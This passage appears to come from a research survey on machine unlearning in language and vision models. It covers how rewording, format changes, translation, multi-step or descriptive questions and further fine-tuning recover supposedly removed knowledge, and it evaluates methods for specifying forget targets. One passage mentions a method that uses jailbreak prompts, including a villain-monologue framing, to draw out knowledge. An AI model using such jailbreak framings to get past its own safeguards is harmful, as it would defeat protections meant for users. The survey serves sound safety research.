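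The first models tested had gone through five epochs of unlearning with a single wording of each question. Worst-case scoring raised the share of facts that these models could still produce by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking only the original question, with the largest increase after RMU. But it also raised the share for the original Llama-3.2-3B by 31 points, to 76 percent. Much of the increase may therefore be unrelated to unlearning, since a small model is sensitive to wording and the test gives it many attempts. If a model had a 5 percent chance of answering each of 15 paraphrases correctly, and the attempts were independent, it would get at least one right 54 percent of the time.

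Chance is a poor explanation for answers recovered by rewording when the original questions recover none. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to forget ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark. After GradDiff, the model answered none of the original questions correctly, but at least one rewording recovered the answer to 22.1 percent of them. Refusal training had almost no effect by this measure. The model still answered 74.8 percent of the questions correctly in at least one wording, compared with 78.6 percent before unlearning.

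The results also depend on how the answers are scored. Many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which compares the order of words in the model's answer with that in a reference answer. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. Singh and colleagues instead used a language model to judge the answers, and six human evaluators largely agreed with its judgments.

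### Where the lost probability goes

After unlearning, a model can also give the same information in different words. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model originally answered that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English", even though the probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20.

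Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities for all possible continuations must add up to one, so lowering one raises others. Let z_j be the model's score for continuation j and p_j its probability. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of gradient ascent against the unwanted continuation y would change them by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

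The most likely alternatives therefore gain the most. If the listed answer has a probability of 0.90, a paraphrase of it 0.08 and an unrelated answer 0.02, the paraphrase's score rises four times as much as the unrelated answer's. Even if neither score changed, lowering the listed answer's probability to 0.01 would leave 0.99 for the other two to share in a ratio of four to one, and the paraphrase would rise from 0.08 to 0.79. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, because the continuations share parameters in a real network.

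Li and colleagues sampled answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood, and tracked each group's probability during unlearning. The most likely answers were also the closest in meaning to the listed answers. Gradient ascent and NPO both made this group more probable at first. Gradient ascent later ruined the model, which repeated the word "always", while under NPO the probability stayed on the paraphrases.

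Their remedy is to sample the model's own confident answers to each forget question and add them to the forget set. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 5 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU. The method scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for a retrained model. The gain was smaller in most of their other TOFU tests. Still, it suggests that a forget set with one answer per question can be incomplete even when it contains every question.

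### Blanks, options and spelled-out answers

Changing a question's format alters it more than paraphrasing does. Ye and colleagues built ORT, a benchmark that covers 200 famous people and measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer in four formats. The fill-in-the-blank items test the same facts as the multiple-choice items, and the ordinary questions test the same facts as questions that ask the model to spell out its answer one character at a time.

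The table shows how far that probability fell in Llama-3-8B, as a percentage of its original value. The number before each slash is for facts to forget, and the number after it is for facts to keep. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer refusing over giving its old answer.

| Method | Questions | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
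| DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |

Ye and colleagues call the differences between columns form-dependent bias. Refusal training worked well on questions, the format of its training examples, but had almost no effect on multiple choice. It lowered the probability of right answers to questions by 58 percent for the people it was supposed to remove, but also by 48 percent for knowledge it was supposed to keep. The model apparently learned mostly to refuse questions, whoever they were about.

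This is close to a pure case of shortcut unlearning, which the training examples help explain. Ye and colleagues based their experiments on RWKU, where, according to Singh and colleagues, refusal training doesn't use a retain set. No example then distinguishes questions about the target person from questions in general. The damage is also easy to miss on multiple-choice tests. Refusal training and DPO barely changed scores on two such tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers.

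By contrast, gradient ascent and NPO affected knowledge of the people to be forgotten much more than the retained knowledge in every format. The effect was weaker when the answer didn't use the tokens that training had made less likely, as with multiple-choice answers, which are letters, and spelled-out answers, which use fragments of words.

Part of the multiple-choice result comes from the test itself, because a model that knows nothing still gives the right option some probability. With four options, that would be 25 percent by guessing. Gradient ascent's drop from 71.5 to 57.2 percent would then cover 31 percent of the distance to the guessing level, compared with 20 percent of the distance to zero. Refusal training's drop to 67.4 percent would still cover only 9 percent of the distance to the guessing level.

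The spelled-out test can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. In Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 percent for the facts it was meant to remove and by 72 percent for the facts it was meant to keep, because the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers.

Refusal training and DPO used questions and answers, while gradient ascent and NPO used running text, so the experiment can't show whether the algorithm or the format of the examples caused the difference between the two groups. Training the same method once on each format would separate the two possible causes.

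New formats don't always recover more than paraphrases do. Singh and colleagues tested models that had trained on the forget set for 60 epochs. When they added fill-in-the-blank items and hints to their worst-case test, the share of recoverable facts rose from 3 to 4 percent for NPO and didn't change for any other method.

### Naming a face and confirming a name

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can fail in the same way. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model forget the faces of three celebrities and keep those of seven others. They asked the model to name the person in a photograph, reworded the question, and then asked whether the photograph showed a particular person. The table gives the percentage of photographs the model recognized, first for the forgotten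 people and then for the retained ones.

| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77 / 81 | 83 / 81 | 98 / 99 |
| NPO | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| RAZOR | 6 / 40 | 7 / 41 | 93 / 95 |
| Mmunlearner | 0 / 87 | 0 / 91 | 41 / 99 |
| HFRU | 0 / 99 | 0 / 100 | 4 / 99 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to these methods, but the yes/no question strongly affected two of them. After RAZOR, the model named 6 percent of the faces it was meant to forget, but it confirmed the right name for 93 percent when asked yes or no.

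That 93 percent score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts every "yes" as recognition, so a model that always said yes would seem to remember every face. Questions with the wrong name would show whether RAZOR's model was recognizing people or saying yes regardless of the name. This is less of a concern for Mmunlearner and HFRU, whose models said yes much more often for retained faces than for forgotten ones.

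HFRU changes only the vision encoder, the part of the network that processes the image. It uses reinforcement learning to penalize answers that contain words associated with the target. Lin and colleagues think changing the visual representation works better than changing how the model writes. However, RAZOR also changes only the vision encoder, so the choice of component can't be the whole explanation.

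They also added hints that didn't identify the person, such as a description of a veteran coach of competitive teams before a question about the football manager Alex Ferguson. With the hints, recognition of forgotten faces rose from 46 to 79 percent after RMU and from 6 to 15 percent after RAZOR, but stayed near zero after HFRU. The original model's recognition also rose, from 77 to 90 percent, a gain of 13 points. RAZOR's 9-point gain is therefore no more than a hint might add without any unlearning, but RMU's 33-point gain is harder to explain that way.

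### Questions in other languages

Translating a question changes every word except perhaps the names. The largest test, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), covers 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning with a forget set in one language, fewer than 20 percent of the routes to the knowledge through other languages were blocked as fully as the route through that language.

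*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken substantially across more distant languages and scripts. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning in English with GradDiff left a model's behavior in French stable, while unlearning in French disturbed its behavior in English. Similarity in structure and vocabulary predicted these effects better than similarity in sound.

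*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation based on shared parameters. If a model stores the English and French versions of a fact in overlapping parameters, an update that removes one version also damages the other. If the overlap is only partial, traces of the other version remain. In the gradient diagnostic, partial overlap means that the inner product of the English and French gradients is positive but smaller than that of the English gradient with itself.

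*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) taught models facts in one language and tested them in another. Scores rose when the prompt let the model use the language in which it had learned the facts, so the model could evidently retrieve some information that it couldn't express in the language of the question. Unlearning also tended to spread further between language pairs with larger gains (r = 0.50), though this correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

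Knowledge that survives in another language isn't always a failure of removal. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) distinguishes removing a fact in every language from removing it in one language only, two goals that earlier work had treated as one. English examples fit both goals, just as the English chess questions fitted both "about chess" and "about chess, in English". A right answer in French is under-forgetting if the developer had the first goal, and a wrong answer in French is over-forgetting if the developer had the second. A benchmark therefore has to specify the goal before answers can be scored.

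Nor is the survival inevitable, since French and Spanish questions recovered nothing further after JensUn++.

### Questions that take more than one step

Some indirect questions take several steps to answer. *GONE* (2026) uses a language model to write such questions from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A two-step question may have at most 25 words, must have exactly the fact to forget as its answer, and can't contain that answer. If the fact to forget is Stephen King's birth year, "In which year was the author of *Carrie* born?" would qualify, because the tested model has to identify King as the author and then recall that he was born in 1947. Referring to *Carrie* as the novel behind Brian De Palma's 1976 film would add a third step.

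*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) applied several recovery techniques to models that had undergone unlearning with five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. On most of the models, the techniques recovered more forgotten answers with multi-step questions than with single-step ones, although they also recovered a substantial share with single-step questions. This result is unexpected because multi-step questions ought to be harder. If a model gets each of two steps right 80 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets both right 64 percent of the time.

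The likely reason is that the forget set contains direct questions, so unlearning does the most damage to the model's ability to answer questions of that kind. RMU's weakness on SUITE's indirect questions fits this explanation.

### People described but not named

Maharjan and Liu (2026) removed the name altogether in *ShadowBench*. Each item gives a description of someone called only "the subject" and asks which of several other facts is true of the same person. A question about Elon Musk might describe the Hyperloop transport concept and include his company Neuralink among the options. The wrong options concern people of the same gender and similar fame, from within 25 years of the target, so that a model can't eliminate them by pronoun or period. The researchers also checked by hand that each description fitted only one person.

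These questions are difficult even without unlearning. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 74 percent of the questions about well-known people in technology when they included the name, and 62 percent when they didn't. For the unlearning experiment, Maharjan and Liu therefore kept only questions that the original model had solved by explicitly identifying the person, so its starting score was 100 percent. They then used 300 questions and answers to make two models forget Musk.

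| Model and method | Right answers about Musk | Right answers about retained people | Musk's name appears in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GradDiff | 68.8% | 73.7% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 64.9% | 75.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, GradDiff | 40.0% | 52.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 35.0% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

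After NPO, Qwen gave much worse answers to direct questions about Musk, but it still answered 64.9 percent of the questions that described him and wrote his name in its reasoning in 92.2 percent of cases. Accuracy on retained people fell by 24 points, so only about 11 of the 35 points it lost on Musk were specific to him.

Llama seems to have forgotten more about Musk, but it lost nearly as much about the people whose information it was supposed to retain. After NPO, its accuracy was 35.0 percent on questions about Musk and 36.5 percent on questions about the others. Its ability to predict ordinary text also deteriorated badly. Maharjan and Liu attribute the apparent forgetting to this general damage.

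The names in Qwen's reasoning suggest that the forgetting was tied to something narrower than the word "Musk". Writing the name seems to have helped Qwen answer, but it should have made the next step harder if the name itself had blocked the knowledge. When the researchers told Qwen not to mention the person's name in its reasoning on 50 items it had answered correctly, its accuracy dropped from 100 to 63 percent. Some of that drop may come from the awkward instruction, which could also disrupt reasoning about people the model had never been trained to forget.

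Results varied for five other people. After NPO, accuracy on two well-known figures from sports and entertainment was 79.0 and 36.6 percent, and the name appeared in about three quarters of the answers. For three obscure people, accuracy was between 60 and 90 percent, but the model never wrote the name. Maharjan and Liu take this as evidence of direct links between a person's attributes. The model could also have chosen the option that best fit the description, which requires no knowledge of the person.

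### Three explanations for a right answer

After a fact has supposedly been removed, a model can still answer a reworded question correctly because the examples specified only one wording of the fact, because the algorithm only suppressed the output, or because the model inferred the fact from other knowledge that it was right to keep. Only the first explanation means that the examples pointed to the wrong target. The explanations can overlap, since a model that has lost only one wording must still have the fact somewhere, but each predicts something that the others don't.

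If the examples specify a wording rather than a concept, adding the missing wordings should solve the problem without any change to the algorithm or the amount of training. Singh and colleagues ran a close version of this comparison. They trained models for either 10 epochs on five paraphrases of each question or 60 epochs on one wording, which is a similar amount of training. In the worst-case test, the share of recoverable facts was lower with paraphrases only for RMU, at 12 percent compared with 19 percent for the single wording. It was higher with paraphrases for GradDiff (2 percent compared with 0) and NPO (6 percent compared with 3).

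More training on the same wording seems to have helped a great deal. The 43-point gap after five epochs of RMU on one wording means that at least 43 percent of the facts were recoverable. After 60 epochs, the figure was 19 percent. For short factual questions, then, failure on paraphrases may be a sign of unfinished training, and a single wording can be enough to specify the fact.

This doesn't extend to every kind of rewording. On SUITE's reverse questions, the examples probably explain NPO's failure but not RMU's. In ORT, the loss of retained questions after refusal training also suggests that the examples were the cause, though Ye and colleagues didn't test whether adding retained questions to the training would have prevented it.

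If the algorithm only suppressed the output, further training on unrelated material should bring the answer back. Such training can't teach the fact again, so a returning answer would suggest that the model had kept it. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 200 general questions about subjects such as geography and sports, then repeated the worst-case test. In the table, "KL version" means training the model towards a fixed refusal with the KL divergence instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that JensUn uses.

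| Method | Recoverable after unlearning | Recoverable after unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% |
| KL version | 1% | 40% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% |

GradDiff and the KL version passed the paraphrase test almost perfectly, but much of the knowledge was still in the model. The model treated with RMU did worse on paraphrases but recovered very little of the knowledge. Results on reworded questions are therefore a poor guide to whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped expressing it. All four methods used the same questions, so the examples can't explain the difference. The KL version also used a smaller step size than JensUn, so the choice of divergence may not be the only cause of the difference between those two.

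**If the model inferred the answer**, a model that had never learned the fact should do about as well. Suppose a developer removes Stephen King's year of birth but keeps the facts that *Carrie* came out in April 1974 and that King was 26 at the time. The model can still work out by subtraction that he was born in 1947 or 1948. This counts as a failure only if the developer meant to remove everything that implies the year, and Yoon and colleagues say the data can't determine that kind of choice.

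Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data can show whether inference from the remaining data explains the unlearned model's answers. Li and colleagues made this comparison for an NPO model, using the invented authors in TOFU. A language model judged the NPO model's answers to be considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than the retrained model's were. The NPO model therefore retained something that the retrained model lacked, and inference from the remaining data can't fully explain its answers.

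In TOFU, however, a model can infer little, because one fact about an invented author rarely predicts another. Facts about real people predict one another more often, but neither Singh and colleagues nor Maharjan and Liu could easily retrain a model without the facts they studied, which came from its original training data. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide what to leave out for the Musk experiment. A model trained on articles about Neuralink and the Hyperloop that barely mention Musk might still connect the two, and whether that answer is a failure depends on whether those articles belong in S-full.

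## Attempts to specify the target differently

A request to make a model forget Elon Musk gives only a name, which someone has to turn into examples. As the chess case showed, examples alone may not identify the concept the developer means. Researchers have tried to get the missing information from the model itself, a second model, a written description, the retain set, or the name alone.

### Letting a model write the list

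Kim and colleagues showed that forget sets do damage when they don't match what a model knows. They then proposed building the forget set from the model's own answers. In their procedure, CONFS, the developer supplies only a name.

1. The target model recalls everything it can about the person, five times over.
2. GPT-4o, another language model, turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, and splits claims that contain several facts.
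3. If the object has attributes of its own, as a book has a publication year, CONFS asks the target model for them. The model may reply that it doesn't know.
4. GPT-4o writes questions about each fact.
5. The target model answers every question five more times, and CONFS drops the questions for which the new answers mostly contradict the original one.

The last step checks only whether the model's answers are consistent. If the model always gives the same wrong birthplace, that birthplace stays on the list, because the model would keep giving it to users.

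For 20 invented authors from TOFU, the consistency check cut the list from 757 questions to 300. The share of questions that matched a fact from the training data rose from 23 to 43 percent, and the list still covered 38 percent of the training facts. Kim and colleagues think these figures understate the overlap, because the matching rule doesn't count cases where several short questions together cover one long answer. But in one of their examples, the training data give an author's birthplace as Tehran, while the question on the list is where the author lives. These are different facts, so some of the mismatches are real errors.

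The next table shows the average probability of the right answer after gradient ascent with different forget sets. Before gradient ascent, the average was 0.99 for both groups of facts.

| Forget set | Questions | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training questions | 400 | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Free recall by a language model | 392 | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
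| CONFS | 300 | 0.372 | 0.621 |

CONFS gave by far the most selective forgetting, perhaps because short questions about single facts suit gradient ascent better, or because the shorter list led to fewer updates. The list's accuracy can't be the reason, since the original training questions are the correct list and gave almost no selectivity. With GradDiff, which has a retain term, the correct list was more selective than CONFS (0.448 and 0.843, compared with 0.521 and 0.781).

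For ten real people, replacing RWKU's forget set with CONFS made almost no difference to gradient ascent or NPO, but it did help refusal training. There, the score on direct questions about the person fell to 0.368 instead of staying at 0.525, though the score on related knowledge also fell, from 0.529 to 0.488. Building a list takes about four minutes per person on one GPU, and open models can replace GPT-4o with little loss of accuracy. The procedure covers facts about people and other entities, not skills or long narratives.

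CONFS produces about 15 questions per author, few enough for someone to read and correct. Without that correction, the model's associations determine the target. The list for Donald Trump includes his father's name and the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA. The agreement is as much a part of the history of North American trade as it is of Trump's, and naming him as the target doesn't specify whether the model should forget it.

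Developers who want to remove a whole subject need a broader list. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini divide a subject into subtopics and write a textbook about it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *From Domains to Instances* that text from another source may not match the target model's knowledge. In their procedure, BiForget, the target model generates the examples, and GPT-5 supplies only the prompt templates.

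To cover a subject, the model first lists relevant concepts or characters, then writes about each until new text adds little variety. A second stage looks for knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. It uses up to 1,000 jailbreak prompts, including one in which a villain explains his plans to a captured hero. It also has the model write up to 1,000 questions with answers, and keeps those in which even the least expected words have a fairly high probability, a sign of memorization. To cover a single fact, the model only rephrases it.

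Xu and colleagues compared forget sets for hazardous biology using Llama-3-8B and several unlearning methods, including RMU and ELM. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, then on MMLU.

| Forget set | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1% / 63.8% | 71.1% / 63.8% |
| WMDP's research papers | 28.4% / 59.1% | 32.2% / 61.6% |
| Textbook by GPT-4o-mini | 33.0% / 45.0% | 60.2% / 60.1% |
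| BiForget | 26.5% / 62.7% | 29.3% / 57.3% |

The same textbook removed most of the measured knowledge with RMU but little with ELM, so a forget set's effectiveness depends on the algorithm. BiForget worked as well as the research papers that experts had collected, though with ELM it removed more general knowledge. It did worse on cybersecurity, where accuracy after ELM was 33.9 percent with BiForget and 27.1 percent with the official set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which limits the text it can generate.

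Their evidence that the target model is the best writer is thin. For the Harry Potter books, they measured a set's relevance by the distance between its texts and the subject's keyword on a map of text representations. The distance was 14.9 for the target model's text and 18.0 and 19.7 for text by two other models, but they didn't compare how well the three sets worked for unlearning. The books themselves were at 36.4, farther from the keyword than the models' sentences about them. The measure therefore probably gives better scores to text that mentions the name, and a model trained on a forget set full of the name could learn to rely on it as a shortcut.

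Better examples also did not make up for a poor algorithm. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the score for retained knowledge was 20.7 with BiForget and 12.0 with the books, compared with 74.5 for a retrained model. Adding paraphrases of single facts from TOFU helped most methods only slightly. For OBLIVIATE, they raised a measure of similarity to a retrained model from 0.08 to 0.92 when the forget set covered 1 percent of the authors, but only from 0.81 to 0.82 when it covered 10 percent.

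Generating the Harry Potter set took about five hours on one GPU. The developer no longer has to choose passages, but the model's list of topics defines the subject. The target includes Daniel Radcliffe, who played Harry Potter in the films, only if he appears in the model's output.

### Stating the scope in words

A developer could also describe in words the concept that the examples illustrate. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, DeepSeek, to do this. DeepSeek receives each item in the forget set with a short description of the unlearning task. It writes out its reasoning about the request, followed by a refusal that suggests an alternative. The target model then trains on the reasoning and the refusal, while GradDiff lowers the probability of the original text.

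In the chess example, the description could add information missing from the lists. If it were "questions about chess", DeepSeek's reasoning would presumably mention chess and not that the question was in English.

An experiment on hazardous biology supports this explanation. The full method scored 7.0 out of 10 for unlearning and 4.2 out of 10 for retention. When Liao and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the refusals, unlearning rose to 9.0 and retention fell to 2.9. The shorter targets apparently taught the model to refuse too much, as ordinary refusal training does, while the reasoning limited what it refused. The method remained effective when they translated the test questions. Its unlearning score fell by 0.24 in Spanish and 0.47 in Russian.

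The wording of the description matters too. When Liao and colleagues widened the stated scope on TOFU from "author profile" to "personal information", the model wrongly refused questions that only hinted at personal information. A developer can change what the model refuses by rewording the description, which is much easier than collecting new examples, but careless wording can make it refuse the wrong questions.

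The scores are weak evidence of whether the knowledge is gone. DeepSeek both wrote the training targets and judged the answers, so it may have favored its own style. The unlearning score also averages the relevance, firmness and helpfulness of the refusal. GradDiff scored zero on all three because it produced gibberish, even though gibberish reveals nothing about biology. A model that reasons about whether a question is off limits has to recognize the subject, so it must keep some knowledge of it.

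The average for retention also hides a loss. Both the original model and the new one averaged 4.2, but the new model's answers were less specific (2.6, down from 3.5) and less logical (2.9, down from 3.6), which was offset by a gain in readability (7.1, up from 5.5). RMU scored 6.4 for specificity and 5.9 for logic.

The method requires one call to a reasoning model for each forget example. It replaces an ambiguous list with a phrase that DeepSeek has to interpret, and the phrase can be ambiguous too. This is a clear improvement for chess, because most people agree on what the word covers. But with "harmful biological information", DeepSeek still has to classify which questions about viruses are harmful.

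### Finding the target by comparison with the retain set

The two lists together may contain more information than the usual objective extracts from them. In the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born in Taipei", only the last word gives away the fact, but gradient ascent makes all the words less likely. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, identify the words to forget by how much forgetting them would conflict with the retain set. For a word i, the conflict is

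$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) - R^{*} + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \right]$$

where R is the retain loss, R* is its lowest possible value, ℓᵢ is the forget loss on the word, and ℓ_min is the lowest value the forget loss can take. If the model stopped expecting "in" after "was born", it would do worse on every retained biography, so the conflict for "in" is high. It could stop expecting "Taipei" after this author's name at almost no cost.

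Calculating each conflict exactly would require training a model for every word. Yüce and colleagues instead give each word a weight between 0 and 1, computed by a single linear function of the model's internal representation. Their method, ATWU, alternates between updating this function and updating the model, with a preset target for the average weight. They prove that the exact version of this joint problem selects only the right words if the words fall into two groups, one that the model can forget as a whole with little conflict and another in which every word has a distinctly higher conflict.

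On TOFU, ATWU gave a word that annotators had marked for forgetting a higher weight than an unmarked word about 75 percent of the time. Earlier weighting methods reached at most 68 percent, and chance would give 50 percent.

Yüce and colleagues also measured separately how much it helps to know which words to forget and how much it helps to use a better loss. They compared gradient ascent with the loss p^β log p, where p is the probability of the word. This loss is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), so the updates stop lowering a word's probability once it reaches that value, which is about 2 percent for β = 0.25. The scores below, for a model with 1 billion parameters, are the percentage of target knowledge forgotten minus the percentage lost of the knowledge meant to be retained.

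| Word weights | Gradient ascent | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 41.5 |
| Learned | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent with correct labels for which words to forget scored slightly lower than the bounded loss without labels. Adding the labels to the bounded loss more than doubled its score. More informative examples can therefore help a great deal, but only if the algorithm can use them. The full version of ATWU, which also uses the weight to adjust β, scored 78.1 without any labels.

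On larger models, ATWU scored 91.7 on TOFU and 58.7 on ten famous people, higher than every other method compared. Each result comes from a single run, and the gains were smaller when the forget set was very small. ATWU needs no second model and adds little computation.

This definition depends heavily on the retain set. The older Challenger data had no retained examples about the shuttle, so forgetting the word "Challenger" would conflict with almost nothing, and it would count as a word to forget. The retained questions in SUITE about the shuttle's other flights would create a conflict.

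Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Learning What to Forget*, apply a similar comparison to whole texts. Their method, MAMUSHI, trains a small neural network to tell forget texts from retained texts, using a language model's internal representations. The network's output estimates

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are again the distributions of unwanted and retained texts. MAMUSHI puts the texts with the highest ratio first. A text that is 20 times as common among unwanted texts as among retained ones therefore comes before a text that is only twice as common, however typical of the unwanted material the second one is.

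For distributional unlearning, Mohanty and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible for any fixed number of deletions, both in distance from p₁ and in closeness to p₂. Unlike the earlier results for bell curves, the proof doesn't assume the distributions have a particular shape.

They tested MAMUSHI's order on a language model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, including posts on an unwanted topic. The goal was to undo half of the unwanted posts' effect on the model's predictions of such posts. With retraining, this took 24 percent of the unwanted posts in MAMUSHI's order and 62 percent in random order. With NegGrad+, it took 21 and 61 percent, and with SalUn, 36 and 40 percent. The check on side effects was loose, since a run passed even if perplexity on retained posts, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, rose more than fivefold.

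This makes forgetting more efficient, but it doesn't make the target clearer. The developer has already sorted the texts, and the ranking may put the most informative ones last. The French chess prose that clarified the target in the chess example resembles the retained French prose more than any other forget example does, so a classifier would probably give it the lowest ratio. Mohanty and colleagues mention a related limit in their method, which treats harassment, threats and discrimination as one kind of unwanted text even though they differ in severity.

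### A name in place of examples

After finding that forgetting depended on the form of the question, Ye and colleagues tried to edit the model's internal representation of the person, which all forms of the question have in common. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), makes the model treat one person as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump.

ROCR first runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and records the average activation k_f inside one layer at the last token of the name. It also records the layer's average output for each of the two names, h_f for King and h_t for Trump. It then changes a single weight matrix. From the formula that Ye and colleagues give, it follows that an input with activation k has its output shifted by

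$$\frac{k^\top P\,k_f}{1 + k_f^\top P\,k_f}\,(h_t - h_f)$$

P removes every direction that the model uses for a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, which serve as a retain set. If k_f^⊤Pk_f is 9, the representation of King moves nine tenths of the way to that of Trump. In that case, an activation for which k^⊤Pk_f is 1 moves a tenth of the way, and one that lies entirely within the Wikipedia directions doesn't move.

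In Llama-3-8B, ROCR lowered the probability of correct answers about the people the model was meant to forget by 71 percent for ordinary questions, 60 percent for fill-in-the-blank items, 29 percent for spelled-out answers and 24.5 percent for multiple choice. For the people it was meant to remember, the drops were between 2 and 8 percent. All the drops for the people to forget were larger than with the four training methods, but the multiple-choice drop went only 38 percent of the way to the level of guessing. The results therefore still depended on the question format, though less strongly. Each edit takes seconds once the developer has processed the Wikipedia sample for that model.

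The name identifies the person but not which facts about him to remove, and ROCR can't remove King's birth year while keeping his novels. The replacement also affects what the model loses. King and Trump are both Americans born in the 1940s, so a model that confuses them can still get King's nationality and decade of birth right. With another horror writer as the replacement, it would probably still get King's genre right. A less similar replacement should remove more, but the model then gives false answers about King where a refusal might have been better. The four formats also don't include descriptions such as "the author of *Carrie*", which might not produce the activation that triggers the redirection.

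Developers of text-to-image generators also often start from a word. They name an object or a style, and an erasure method changes the network so that it stops drawing what they named. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the erasure can be too narrow or too broad. After "car" was erased, the generator could still draw a red car, and erasing "red car" affected its pictures of a red bus. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a generator that still used Van Gogh's style for a prompt requesting a painting of a starry night, even after "Van Gogh style" had been erased.

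*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested related concepts more systematically. Erasure degraded pictures of things that look like the target, things that are often paired with it, and broader or narrower categories.

Erasing a concept sometimes stops its synonyms from working too. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a test that removed five kinds of object at once. Under two common methods, UCE and ESD, synonyms of the removed objects mostly stopped working, but so did many synonyms of objects that the generator was supposed to keep. Part of this effect comes from the test itself, because even before any erasure, an image classifier gave the expected label to only 58.5 percent of the pictures generated from synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". This low baseline makes erasure look more complete than it is and retention look worse.

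Only some of these failures come from an unclear target word. Every red car is a car, so the word "car" clearly covered red cars, but the method failed to remove them. "Starry night" is ambiguous because it describes an ordinary scene and is also the name of a famous Van Gogh painting. A developer removing "Van Gogh style" might want the generator to refuse the prompt, paint the scene in another style, or respond as it did before, and the target phrase doesn't specify which. The developer could specify this by adding a few prompts with the desired results, but those would also be examples.

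## Ways of checking what was removed

The developer has to find out which concept the model lost, whether the target was specified by a list, a description or a name. A score near zero on the forget set is consistent with the removal of any concept that covers that set, so the developer also needs tests whose results would differ depending on which concept was removed.

### Varying topic and form separately

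A crossed test combines each value of the target with each value of a suspected shortcut. For example, a developer who tried to remove a topic might suspect that the model lost the ability to answer questions instead. The developer would then test the model on the target topic and on another topic, using both questions and prose passages with a missing word for each.

| Test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
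|---|---|---|---|
| Target topic, question form | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| Target topic, prose | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Other topic, question form | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Other topic, prose | 80% | 78% | 2 |

The average loss due to topic comes from comparing items with the same form, and the average loss due to form comes from comparing items on the same topic:

$$\text{topic} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(70-50)+(5-2)\right] = 11.5, \qquad \text{form} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(70-5)+(50-2)\right] = 56.5$$

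The model mainly lost the question format rather than the target topic. A developer who tested only questions on the target topic and prose on the other topic would have seen scores of 10 and 78 percent, which would have made the removal look almost perfect.

The two averages can't identify every candidate. If the model had lost only questions about the target topic, the losses would be 70, 0, 0 and 0, and both averages would be 35. In the example, the 50-point loss on questions about the other topic rules this out. Sample size also matters, because with 100 items in each group, each average has a standard error of about 6 points. The effect of topic is then only about twice its standard error, while the effect of form is almost ten times its standard error.

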